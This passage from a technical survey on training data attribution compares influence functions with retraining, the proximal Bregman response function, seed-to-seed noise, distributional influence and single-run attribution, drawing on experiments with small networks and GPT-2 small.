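**The proximity gap** comes from damping. The constant $\lambda$ on the Hessian's diagonal keeps the inverse stable where the loss is almost flat or curves downwards, but it also changes the problem. Suppose we add a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters:

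$$R(\theta) - \frac{1}{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

The penalty has second derivative $\lambda$ in every direction, so including it in the derivation of the influence function replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$. A damped estimate is therefore an estimate for a model whose movement is restrained by the penalty. In a direction with curvature $h$, damping multiplies the predicted movement by $h/(h + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value Bae and colleagues mostly use, damping leaves 99% of the predicted movement in a direction with curvature 0.1, half in one with curvature 0.001, and 1% in one with curvature 0.00001.

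Damping the Hessian itself works only if $\lambda$ is larger than the steepest downward curvature. In a ResNet image classifier studied by Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), the most negative curvature was about $-5$, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 5, while typical penalties were around 0.0001. Bae and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so any positive damping is enough.

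**The non-convergence gap** arises when training stopped early. Take the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, and suppose that training stopped when the fit had reached 3, on its way to 4. If we leave out the 10 and continue training, the fit falls to 2, a change of $-1$. Continuing with all four numbers would have raised it to 4, so removing the 10 makes a difference of $-2$. The other $+1$ is the effect of training for longer.

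To remove this drift, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one that the finished model already minimises. The result is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Writing $h(x, \theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$, it is the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n D_j\big(h(x_j, \theta),\, h(x_j, \theta^s)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z_i, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

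The sum penalises the model for changing its predictions on the training data. The middle term rewards it for doing worse on $z_i$, which is how the removal enters. The last term is the leash from damping. The penalty $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which means the loss minus its tangent at the old prediction. If $\ell(y, t_j)$ is the loss when the output is $y$ and the target is $t_j$, and $y^s$ is the finished model's output, then

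$$D_j(y, y^s) = \ell(y, t_j) - \ell(y^s, t_j) - \nabla_y \ell(y^s, t_j)^\top (y - y^s).$$

It is zero when the prediction stays the same and grows as the prediction moves. For half the squared error, it reduces to $\frac{1}{2}(y - y^s)^2$, which does not depend on the target. For a classifier with the usual loss, minimizing the sum amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

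**The linearization error** comes from replacing the network's outputs with straight-line approximations around $\theta^s$, and the loss with a quadratic function of the outputs. The minimisation then has an exact solution,

$$\theta^s + \frac{1}{n}(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta^s),$$

which is the damped influence estimate. In the half-trained mean, without damping, the PBRF for removing the 10 moves the fit from 3 to 0.67, and the influence estimate moves it to 1.25. The distance between 0.67 and 1.25 is linearization error. Neither number is 2, the fit after retraining.

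**The solver error** comes from approximating the inverse of $G + \lambda I$. Bae and colleagues use LiSSA, an iterative procedure that approximates the product of the inverse and a vector by summing a fixed number of terms of a series.

### Twenty removals per network

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues picked 20 training examples at random for each model and solved every problem in the chain for each example. The size of a part is the average distance between the outputs of two neighbouring solutions on the training set. Their cold starts reused the original starting parameters and data order, with half as many passes again at the end. They are therefore closer to a repeat of one particular run than to an average over new runs. Four of the models give a fair picture:

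| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

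Sizes are comparable only within a row, because different models' outputs have different scales. In the three networks, the gaps are far larger than the errors. The small transformer, a two-layer language model, is the least clear case, because its two errors add up to about a quarter of its proximity gap.

Bae and colleagues also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the measured ones, for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The figures are ordinary (Pearson) correlations with the influence estimate:

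| Network | Retraining from a cold start | Retraining from a warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals are enough to establish the contrast but not much more. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.98 from 20 pairs puts the true value between about 0.95 and 0.99, and 0.81 puts it between about 0.57 and 0.92. The 0.09 for ResNet-20 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.5. So influence estimates clearly track the PBRF better than retraining, but they could still correlate moderately with retraining.

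The exact figure of −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron deserves little weight. The rank correlation for the same network is 0.01, so a few extreme values probably make the figure negative. An appendix also gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same network and data. With about 6,000 training images and one retraining per removal, much of the measured change may be due to chance, so some of the disagreement could come from the measurement rather than the estimate.

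They then varied the width, depth, weight decay and training time of a multilayer perceptron on MNIST. Widening the network reduced the linearization error, in line with earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found. Weight decay reduced all five parts, which fits the earlier result that it improves agreement with retraining. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap.

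Stronger damping reduced the solver and linearization errors but widened the proximity gap. A researcher who raises the damping until those errors are small therefore gets a more accurate estimate of something less like the result of retraining. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. Their case for the accuracy of influence functions is therefore strongest for single examples, although people who want explanations usually ask about groups.

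### Why predictions fade with further training

The chain of problems locates the disagreement by measurement. Schioppa and colleagues instead analyze the mathematics of training, and they find that convexity, the most criticized assumption, matters less than it seems. If the Hessian at the final parameters is invertible, slightly changing an example's weight creates a new stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) nearby. The influence function correctly gives the direction and rate of this shift, but training on the changed loss is not guaranteed to end at the new point.

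To see why it may not, compare two training runs with the same starting parameters and the same batches, where one run gives an example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L_t$ on the batch at step $t$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left[\nabla L_t(\theta_t) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)\right].$$

Let $\delta_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change with $\epsilon$. Differentiating the update at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

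$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. The last term is the new push from the example. The term before it carries forward the difference that has already built up, and the curvature determines whether that difference shrinks or grows. With a learning rate of 0.01, a direction of curvature 5 multiplies the difference by 0.95 at each step, so old pushes die away. A direction of curvature $-5$ multiplies it by 1.05, and if the curvature stayed the same for 100 steps, the difference would grow about 130-fold.

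TracIn, a popular method that adds up gradient products from several saved stages of training, counts the pushes but leaves out this multiplication. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the distance between the two runs is at most

$$C \epsilon S\left(1 + e^{2AS}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $C$ limits the size of the extra push and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change. An upper limit need not be what happens in practice, so they measured the distance. They gave 16 training examples extra weight while continuing to train BERT, a language model, on classifying the sentiment of sentences, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The distance did grow exponentially in both, quickly at first and then more slowly. After enough steps the runs are too far apart for an extrapolation from a tiny change in weight.

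The next experiment tested the predictions themselves. Schioppa and colleagues chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, slightly reduced the weight of each training example in turn, and continued training from a saved model. They kept the batches in the same order so that random differences between runs could not account for a mismatch. For BERT, the correlation between the influence scores and the measured changes in loss was high after a few steps, then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never high, with TracIn peaking at about 0.3, but it declined more slowly. The rate of decline also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. BERT's correlation lasted longer with plain gradient descent.

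They conclude that influence functions can at most predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. This is a narrower defence than the one Bae and colleagues make. The PBRF keeps the model's predictions and parameters close to their starting values, so the solution doesn't drift away with longer optimisation. Ordinary further training lacks this constraint, so the estimates stay accurate for a short time at best.

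The solver also mattered more here than in the tests by Bae and colleagues. When Schioppa and colleagues used conjugate gradients, a standard way to compute the product with the inverse Hessian, the scores had no predictive power, because the procedure assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. A related procedure without that assumption solved the problem. Some reported failures of influence functions may therefore be numerical faults, unrelated to which counterfactual is right.

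### Further training as the standard

People who download a model often can't repeat its training, because they may have the final parameters and the training data but not the training program or any record of the run. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that the goal of attribution in this situation should be to measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, since measuring how much the example contributed to the model requires the training procedure.

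The proposed standard is to train the finished model further, both with and without the example, and compare the results:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[f(q, \theta^s + \Delta_{-i}(\xi)) - f(q, \theta^s + \Delta(\xi))\right].$$

Here $\Delta(\xi)$ is the change in the parameters from further training on all the data, $\Delta_{-i}(\xi)$ is the change from further training without $z_i$, and $\xi$ represents the random choices, which the formula averages over. The subtraction removes the effect of training for longer. For the half-trained mean, it gives $2 - 4 = -2$, which is the true leave-one-out effect. It always gives the true effect for a model with a single minimum if the training reaches that minimum.

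Bae and colleagues had tried a similar two-stage procedure in an appendix, without the averaging. On four datasets, its results correlated with the influence estimates at 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for warm-start retraining and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. Correcting for the extra training therefore restores much, but not all, of the agreement.

Wei and colleagues show that many existing methods are approximations to further training. If the change in the parameters is small and we ignore curvature, the difference between training with and without $z_i$ is proportional to $\nabla L(z_i, \theta^s)$, so the score is proportional to

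$$\nabla f(q, \theta^s)^\top \nabla L(z_i, \theta^s).$$

This is the gradient product, which takes very little computation. Including curvature gives the damped influence function, plus a correction for a model that has not converged. Existing methods drop the correction. In the half-trained mean, the correction changes the influence estimate from $-1.75$ to $-1.5$, the same value the influence function gives for the fully trained model.

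They then tested the approximations on networks for four tabular datasets, a CIFAR-10 image classifier and BERT for sentiment. For each dataset they left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and averaged over 100 random orders of the data. BERT alone took 5,000 training runs and about 1,000 GPU hours. They scored agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

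The gradient product did best after a little further training and then got worse. The influence functions that use more of the curvature were steadier, but within the amount of training tested they never matched the gradient product at its best. On images and text, agreement was much lower for every method. Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not resemble further training at all in those cases, and they leave open how much further training is right. With BERT, the measured effects were close to zero for all but one or two examples, so there was little for any method to predict.

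Averaging over more random orders improved the agreement on every dataset, mostly within the first 10 or 20 orders. Single runs of further training are evidently noisy, so some of the poor correlations in earlier tests probably came from noise in the target. But noise is unlikely to be the main reason the scores disagree with retraining. Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch without each example on two regression datasets, and the scores of all the gradient-based methods were nearly uncorrelated with the results.

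### Sensitivity now and contribution then

The close match with the PBRF is a useful check that the calculation works, but it doesn't establish that the PBRF is what anyone wanted to know. Bae and colleagues defined the PBRF by building in the features that separate the influence formula from retraining. The estimate can therefore miss the PBRF only if a linear approximation is poor for a small change in the parameters or if the solver fails. The linear approximation should be good for one example among thousands, with damping to keep the parameters near their starting values. Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF is a non-standard objective tailored to be close to influence functions, and they find weaker agreement with a more ordinary standard.

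Suppose a developer asks why a language model refuses a harmless request, and a document's influence score is close to zero. On the PBRF reading, this means slightly reducing the document's weight in the finished model would hardly affect the refusal. That can be true even if the model learned to refuse only from that document. In the two-parameter model, the estimate, the PBRF and warm-start retraining all give zero for the example that is solely responsible for the prediction of 3. An example's gradient shrinks as the model fits it better, so a low score may mean only that the model has already fitted the example well.

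A high score doesn't prove that a text contributed either, because the formula gives a score to any text, including one the model never saw. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) use influence scores to decide which example texts should count most in setting a direction that pushes a language model's internal activity towards a concept. The texts need not come from the model's training data. They interpret the scores through the PBRF, as the effect of giving a text more weight while the model otherwise stays close to what it was. That is a sensible thing to measure for steering, but it doesn't show where the model got the concept.

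The PBRF is still a legitimate counterfactual. By Woodward's standard, reducing an example's weight and letting the model adjust is a proper intervention, so "the model is sensitive to this example" can be a true causal claim. But the claim is about how the finished model would change from then on. The examples had their effect during training, and a small adjustment afterwards leaves most of that effect in place. In the egg story, this is like asking what would have happened if the woman had thrown the egg away after frying it, when the shell was already in the bin.

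When a model's training loss has a single minimum, the distinction between sensitivity and contribution makes no practical difference. Influence functions can also be derived as a limit of unrolled differentiation, so they have some connection to the training process even in neural networks. But experiments so far give little reason to expect that a finished network's response to a small change in an example's weight in the training loss will match the effect of never having trained on that example.

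### Whether the uses require retraining

Defenders of influence functions mainly argue that most people who use them don't need exact predictions about retraining. Bae and colleagues tested this by searching for wrong labels. They gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a small version of MNIST, trained a network, and ranked the images by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an image on the model's loss for that same image. An image with a wrong label tends to rank high because the rest of the data pulls the model towards a different answer. When the PBRF was used for the ranking, the top fifth contained over 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions, which closely match the PBRF, also helped find them.

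Inspecting images at random would uncover about a fifth of the wrong labels, so the ranking clearly helps. But random inspection was the only alternative tested, and simply ranking the images by loss might also have done well. The result shows that the scores are useful for finding bad labels, but it is weaker evidence that they accurately estimate what the model would have done without particular images.

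Schioppa and colleagues propose a use that fits their theory more closely. When a model gets a test example wrong, they find the 50 training examples that most support the wrong answer, change their labels to the correct one, and fine-tune the model on them for at most 50 steps. They compared this with doing the same to random training examples labeled with the wrong answer. With BERT, the influential examples corrected far more mistakes than the random ones. With the ResNet, whose influence scores had predicted further training less well, the success rate rose by only 2% and the number of steps fell by 6%. Fine-tuning instead on the examples most opposed to the wrong answer failed for the ResNet, because only 54% of those examples had the correct label.

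This use depends on a prediction about the finished model, which is what influence functions are best at. A developer who planned to delete harmful documents from the dataset and train the next model without them would instead need to know the leave-out effect. A list of the documents to which the current model is most sensitive could miss the ones it has learned most thoroughly.

Where the defenders' answer works best, the result can also be checked without trusting the score. Anyone can look at a flagged image and see whether its label is wrong, and a developer can fine-tune on corrected examples and see whether the mistake goes away. But reading a training document does not show whether a language model would have refused without it. Short of retraining, the score is usually the only evidence for that claim.

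## The view that the question concerns all the models a dataset could produce

Retraining the model once isn't enough to settle such a claim. Suppose a developer deletes the document, trains again, and finds that the new model complies with the request. Training again on the full data with a different seed might also have given a model that complies. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, and changing it gives a neural network different final parameters and, on some queries, different outputs. So "the model without this document" could be any of the models that training on the reduced dataset might produce, just as the deployed model is one of many that the full dataset might have produced.

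One response is to explain the whole collection of models. On this view, a dataset determines a probability distribution over models, and the effect of an example is how that distribution changes when the example is left out. The LDS already uses a simple form of this approach, because its target is the average output of retrained models.

### The error that comes from the seed

Ilyas and Engstrom separate what an attribution method can get right from what it can't. Let $F$ be the output on a query after training on some reduced dataset, which varies with the seed, and let $p$ be a method's prediction of that output. The prediction depends on the dataset but not on the seed, so it is a fixed number. We can split its error into two parts:

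$$p - F = (p - \mathbb{E}[F]) + (\mathbb{E}[F] - F).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The first bracket is constant and the second averages to zero over seeds, so the cross term averages to zero too. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - F)^2] = (p - \mathbb{E}[F])^2 + \mathbb{E}[(F - \mathbb{E}[F])^2].$$

The first term is the reducible error, which is zero when the prediction $p$ equals the average output. The second is the variance of the output between seeds, which is irreducible because it doesn't depend on $p$.

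For example, suppose that without a certain document, the loss on a query is 0.4 for half of all seeds and 0.6 for the other half. Predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.01 every time, which is the lowest possible average, even though no model has a loss of 0.5. Predicting 0.4 is exactly right half the time, but its average squared error is 0.02.

This limit applies only to methods that predict the result of a new, random run. Attribution to a single run starts from the case where the retraining reuses the original run's seed, so $F$ no longer varies and the second term is zero.

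Evaluators can also remove the effect of noise from a method's LDS, though no method can remove it from a prediction. By the formula given earlier, the noise left after averaging 20 runs per subset still lowers the correlation by about 8% for the CIFAR-10 classifier that Vary and colleagues tested. They instead train on each subset with as few as two seeds, estimate the noise variance from the disagreement between the runs, and subtract its contribution from the variance of the measured outputs. With two seeds, this removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 seeds. The corrected score measures how well a method predicts the average model, so a high score doesn't mean the method can predict the next run.

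### Five thousand runs for one example

The effect of one example is usually small compared with the differences between seeds. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, and leaving out one example raises its mean by 0.002. To measure this, we train $n$ models with the example and $n$ without it, all with independent seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two average losses is

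$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{n} + \frac{0.05^2}{n}} = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For 0.002 to equal two standard errors, $\sqrt{2/n}$ must be 0.02, so $n$ must be 5,000. That makes 10,000 training runs for one example, although the 5,000 models trained on the full data can be reused for others. Even then, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the effect about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Detecting the effect four times out of five takes about 9,800 runs per arm. Larger effects need far fewer runs, and a shift of 0.02 would reach two standard errors with 50 per arm.

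Pairing the runs by seed reduces the cost. We train one model with the example and one without it from the same starting parameters and in the same data order, then take the difference within each pair. Luck that affects both models equally cancels out. If the losses of paired models have correlation $r$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$0.05\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}},$$

so the experiment needs $5{,}000(1-r)$ pairs. That is 500 pairs for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 for a correlation of 0.99. Pairing doesn't change the question, because the expected difference within pairs equals the difference between the two means. But it helps only if the paired runs stay similar. Schioppa and colleagues found that runs differing only in the weight of a few examples moved apart exponentially at first, and once two runs are far apart, sharing a seed saves little.

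With the same numbers, one run reveals little about one example. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by how easily someone could tell from the results of training whether an example was in the data. Its measure, $\mu$, is the distance between the means of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 that are as hard to tell apart as the results with and without the example. Here, if the losses are normally distributed, $\mu$ is $0.002/0.05 = 0.04$. Someone who saw one model's loss, and knew the example was as likely to have been in the data as not, could guess correctly at most 50.8% of the time.

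Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from the gradients at successive steps of a single run. Their estimate captures the variation between batches within that run, which may differ from the variation between seeds.

### How often one example stood out

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the effect of a single training example can be distinguished from this noise. They used two datasets small enough to test every pair of a training image and a test image. One had 150 training images of three MNIST digits and 900 test images, for 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, for 250,000 pairs.

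To remove an image, they gave it zero weight in the loss. They trained ten times with different random choices and kept the model from each of the last five passes through the data, which gave 50 models. They did the same with nothing removed. For each pair, they used a t-test to compute a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the training image had no effect. They ran the same test on the influence function estimates.

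| Training data and model | What varied between runs | Mean p-value, measured effect | Mean p-value, influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images, small convolutional network | Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| 150 MNIST images, small convolutional network | Batches only | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images, small convolutional network | Starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 |
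| 500 CIFAR-10 images, small convolutional network | Batches only | 0.487 | 0.484 |
| 150 MNIST images, fine-tuned vision transformer | Batches only | 0.786 | 0.369 |
| All 60,000 MNIST images, small convolutional network | Starting parameters | 0.761 | 0.464 |

In most settings, the noise hid the effect of a typical image. Pairs with a clear effect were rare, though every experiment with a convolutional network found some. The vision transformer had almost none. Keeping the starting parameters fixed made the effects clearer, so much of the noise came from varying them. The last row covers a sample of only 1,000 pairs, because retraining on all of MNIST takes a lot of computation.

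These p-values are better for comparing settings than as literal error rates. Five models from the same run resemble one another, so 50 models provide less evidence than 50 separate runs would, which can make effects look more certain than they are. But a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging 0.5 if no image had any effect, and several of the averages are well above that. Ten runs are also few. By the calculation above, with ten independent runs per arm, an effect has to be about nine tenths of the standard deviation between seeds to reach two standard errors. Many of the effects that didn't stand out may therefore be real but small.

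None of the methods tested gave scores that, when averaged over the trained models, correlated with the average measured effects. One method, which takes the cosine of the angle between two gradients, was far more stable across seeds than the effects measured by retraining. Its mean p-value on the small MNIST dataset was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident, and it shows that a score can be consistent across seeds without being accurate.

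They advise researchers to study attribution scores as distributions, and users to trust a score only when the pair's effect is large compared with the noise. If there are no such pairs, they write, attribution "cannot be used". This advice is hard to follow because finding those pairs seems to require the retraining that attribution is meant to avoid. Their results suggest a partial solution. For most methods, the spread of the scores across trained models correlated with the spread of the measured effects. A user could therefore compute scores on several models trained on the full data and set aside the pairs whose scores vary most, without retraining for each removal.

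### Examples that change the spread

The approach so far treats the variation between seeds as an obstacle to measuring the mean. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the variation is itself something the data affects. Let $P$ be the distribution of the output on a query when models are trained on the full data with random seeds, and $P_{-i}$ the distribution when they are trained without $z_i$. The distributional influence of $z_i$ is

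$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z_i) = D(P, P_{-i}),$$

where $D$ is any chosen measure of the difference between two distributions. They consider three choices:

- **Mean influence** is the mean of $P$ minus the mean of $P_{-i}$. This is the average leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed.
- **Variance influence** is the variance of $P_{-i}$ minus the variance of $P$, so it is positive if removing the example makes the output less predictable.
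- **Wasserstein influence** measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single number such as a loss, we can estimate it by sorting the outputs of equally many models of each kind, matching them in order, and taking the root mean square of the differences.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose the loss on a query is normally distributed with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.05. Removing example A raises the mean to 0.502 without changing the standard deviation, while removing example B doubles the standard deviation without changing the mean.

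| Measure | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | −0.002 | 0 |
| Variance influence | 0 | +0.0075 |
| Wasserstein influence | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The leave-one-out effect of B is zero on average, yet by the Wasserstein measure B matters 25 times as much as A.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show a case like this in a synthetic regression task with one input variable. Removing the training point $x_{30}$ shifts the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing $x_{31}$ shifts the average only modestly but makes the predictions of different models much more spread out, and $x_{31}$ has the largest Wasserstein influence. In effect, $x_{31}$ keeps models trained with different seeds in agreement. Explaining why a model answers a certain kind of query reliably would require finding examples like this, which a ranking by average effect could miss.

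The same thing happens with groups of examples. On a concrete-strength regression dataset and on MNIST, they drew 20 random subsets, each a tenth of the training data, trained 50 small networks without each subset, and ranked the subsets by each measure. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST. The top tenths by mean and variance influence overlapped by only 8% and 11%, about what unrelated rankings would give.

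The appropriate measure depends on what someone plans to do with the models. Panda and colleagues give the example of two suspect training points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only one time in ten, so the average gain is the same. A team that will retrain once is better off removing the first, but a team that trains many models and keeps the best one gains more from removing the second.

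Treating outputs as distributions suggests another reason why attribution methods do so badly in leave-one-out tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the test is "not broken, just noisy". When they removed single examples from the concrete data, the predicted outputs of individual models had almost no correlation with the measured ones. When they averaged both over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%, even though the runs were not paired. So at least some failed comparisons must be due to too few runs. But these predictions came from unrolled differentiation, so the result doesn't show that influence functions computed from one finished model would do as well. On small regression datasets, Wei and colleagues found almost no correlation between influence scores computed that way and the results of retraining.

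### Influence functions as a limit of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues do connect the two methods, by proving that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training goes on. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as the weight of example $z$ is reduced. If every step uses the full dataset, this rate follows the same recursion as before, with the sign of the push reversed because the weight now goes down:

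$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

Suppose the parameters settle at a point $\theta^*$, so that the Hessian and the gradient stop changing. Then $r_t$ stops changing when the two sides are equal, which requires $H r = \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, or

$$r = H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

This is the influence function's formula for how the parameters respond to a reduced weight. It depends only on the curvature where training ended, so the loss doesn't have to be convex earlier in training. The effects of earlier steps fade during the final part of training, but slowly where the curvature is low. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.001, a difference takes about 46,000 steps to shrink to 1% of its original size.

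The full theorem covers training on random batches and makes these assumptions:

- The gradients and second derivatives are bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and the response stay bounded during training.
- The learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- Training ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the response would grow without limit.
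- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component along directions in which the loss is flat, and the curvatures in all other directions stay above some positive value.
- Gradient descent that starts near a minimum reaches one quickly enough, by a path of limited length.

These conditions are much weaker than strict convexity, but they describe training that runs until it converges, and training for large models often stops earlier. In flat directions, where the curvature is zero, old differences also don't fade, so the limit is the influence function plus a remainder that depends on the history of the run. In a test on the concrete data, this remainder had little effect on the predictions, and late in training the predictions of the two methods had a correlation of about 90%.

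Under these conditions, the theorem suggests a way to apply influence functions to distributions of models. We train several models on the full data and shift each model's parameters by $r/n$, using that model's own response. The shifted models then approximate a sample of models trained without the example, so the score from any one model is a single draw. On MNIST, this method found images whose removal reduced the variance between models, as retraining confirmed. But in a broader comparison on small networks, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

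The theorem relates two estimates that both extrapolate from a tiny change in an example's weight. It doesn't show that either one predicts the result of removing an example completely. In the two-parameter model discussed earlier, one example is solely responsible for the prediction of 3. Unrolled differentiation gives zero for that example after long training, as the influence function does.

### Fifty removals from GPT-2 small

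Most of these experiments used small networks for images or tables. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. LoRIF compresses stored gradients to make influence scores practical to compute for very large models, and the test compared it with an earlier compression method, LoGRA.

The training set consisted of 1,024 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the queries were 487 other passages. Before computing any scores, they chose 50 training passages at random to remove, so the test wasn't limited to examples that already had high scores, as Koh and Liang's was. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with one passage missing, a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters, data order and batches. They deleted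 the missing passage from its batch of eight without replacing it, so that no later batch changed.

They averaged the change in each query's loss over the 50 seeds, and averaged the influence scores over the 50 models trained on the full data. For each query, they then computed the rank correlation between the averaged scores and loss changes across the 50 removals. The mean correlation over all queries was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377).

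So influence scores can predict the effect of removing a single passage from a language model's training data, but only moderately well. If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.40 means that the scores put two randomly chosen passages in the right order about 64% of the time. Noise remaining in the measured effects may have lowered the correlation. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of queries, so another 50 passages could give a result outside them. The conditions were also favourable, because one passage in 1,024 is a far larger share of the data than one document in a commercial language model's training set, and because the scores were averaged over 50 models, while someone investigating a deployed model usually has only one set.

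### The model the user asked about

The main objection to this view is that people usually ask about a particular model. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know why the bank's model refused it, and the average behaviour of models that nobody deployed seems irrelevant. Ilyas and Engstrom raise this objection, arguing that existing methods answer questions about learning algorithms, although in practice we often want to know about individual models.

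An average can also hide large effects. Suppose every model trained with a certain document refuses a request with probability 0.6. Without the document, half of all seeds give models that refuse with probability 0.2, and the other half give models that always refuse. The document's average effect is zero, but it changes the probability of refusal by 0.4 for every seed. Wasserstein influence would detect this, but it wouldn't show whether the document made the deployed model more or less likely to refuse.

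Supporters of this view reply that we may learn little about the data from a claim that is true of only one seed. Panda and colleagues trained a network twice on the same MNIST images, swapping only the positions of two images of the digit 1. Existing methods gave one of these images a high influence when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Only the order had changed, so it would be misleading to attribute the difference to the image's content. Rankings of whole blocks of training data can also differ between seeds.

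Attribution can be just as unstable when a model learns by reinforcement from its own attempts at a task. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports three such runs that differed only in their seed. The strength of the behaviour under study, measured with 20 probes, was 1.0 in the first run, 0.4 in the second and 0.7 in the third. An attribution score based on the size of gradients beat chance in the first and third runs, while one based on their direction beat chance in the second and third. Not all of this variation came from training, because the direction score no longer beat chance in the second run when the researchers generated new text from the same saved model.

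Which question to ask depends partly on how the answer will be used. A developer who plans to delete some documents and train a new model will get a new seed, so the average effect is the better guide. The applicant can't use the average in the same way, because the decision came from a model whose seed is already fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that accurate answers about single runs can be averaged over seeds to give the average effect, but an average doesn't determine what happened in any one run. A paired experiment that includes the original seed can answer both questions. It might show that leaving out the documents made refusal less likely in 46 of 50 pairs, but not in the pair with the deployed model's seed. The developer would then have good reason to delete the documents, but the documents would not explain why the deployed model refused.

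## The view that the question concerns one particular training run

Someone asking about a deployed model cares most about one of the 50 pairs in such an experiment, the original run and the same run without the data. Ilyas and Engstrom consider only that pair, and call the problem single-model attribution. When the random choices of the original run are held fixed, the final model depends only on how much weight each training example gets.

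Let $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ be those weights and $F(w)$ the output on the query at the end of the run. In the original run every weight is 1. Setting $w_i$ to 0 removes $z_i$, so the leave-one-out effect is

$$\Delta_i(q) = F(1, \dots, 1, 0, 1, \dots, 1) - F(1, \dots, 1),$$

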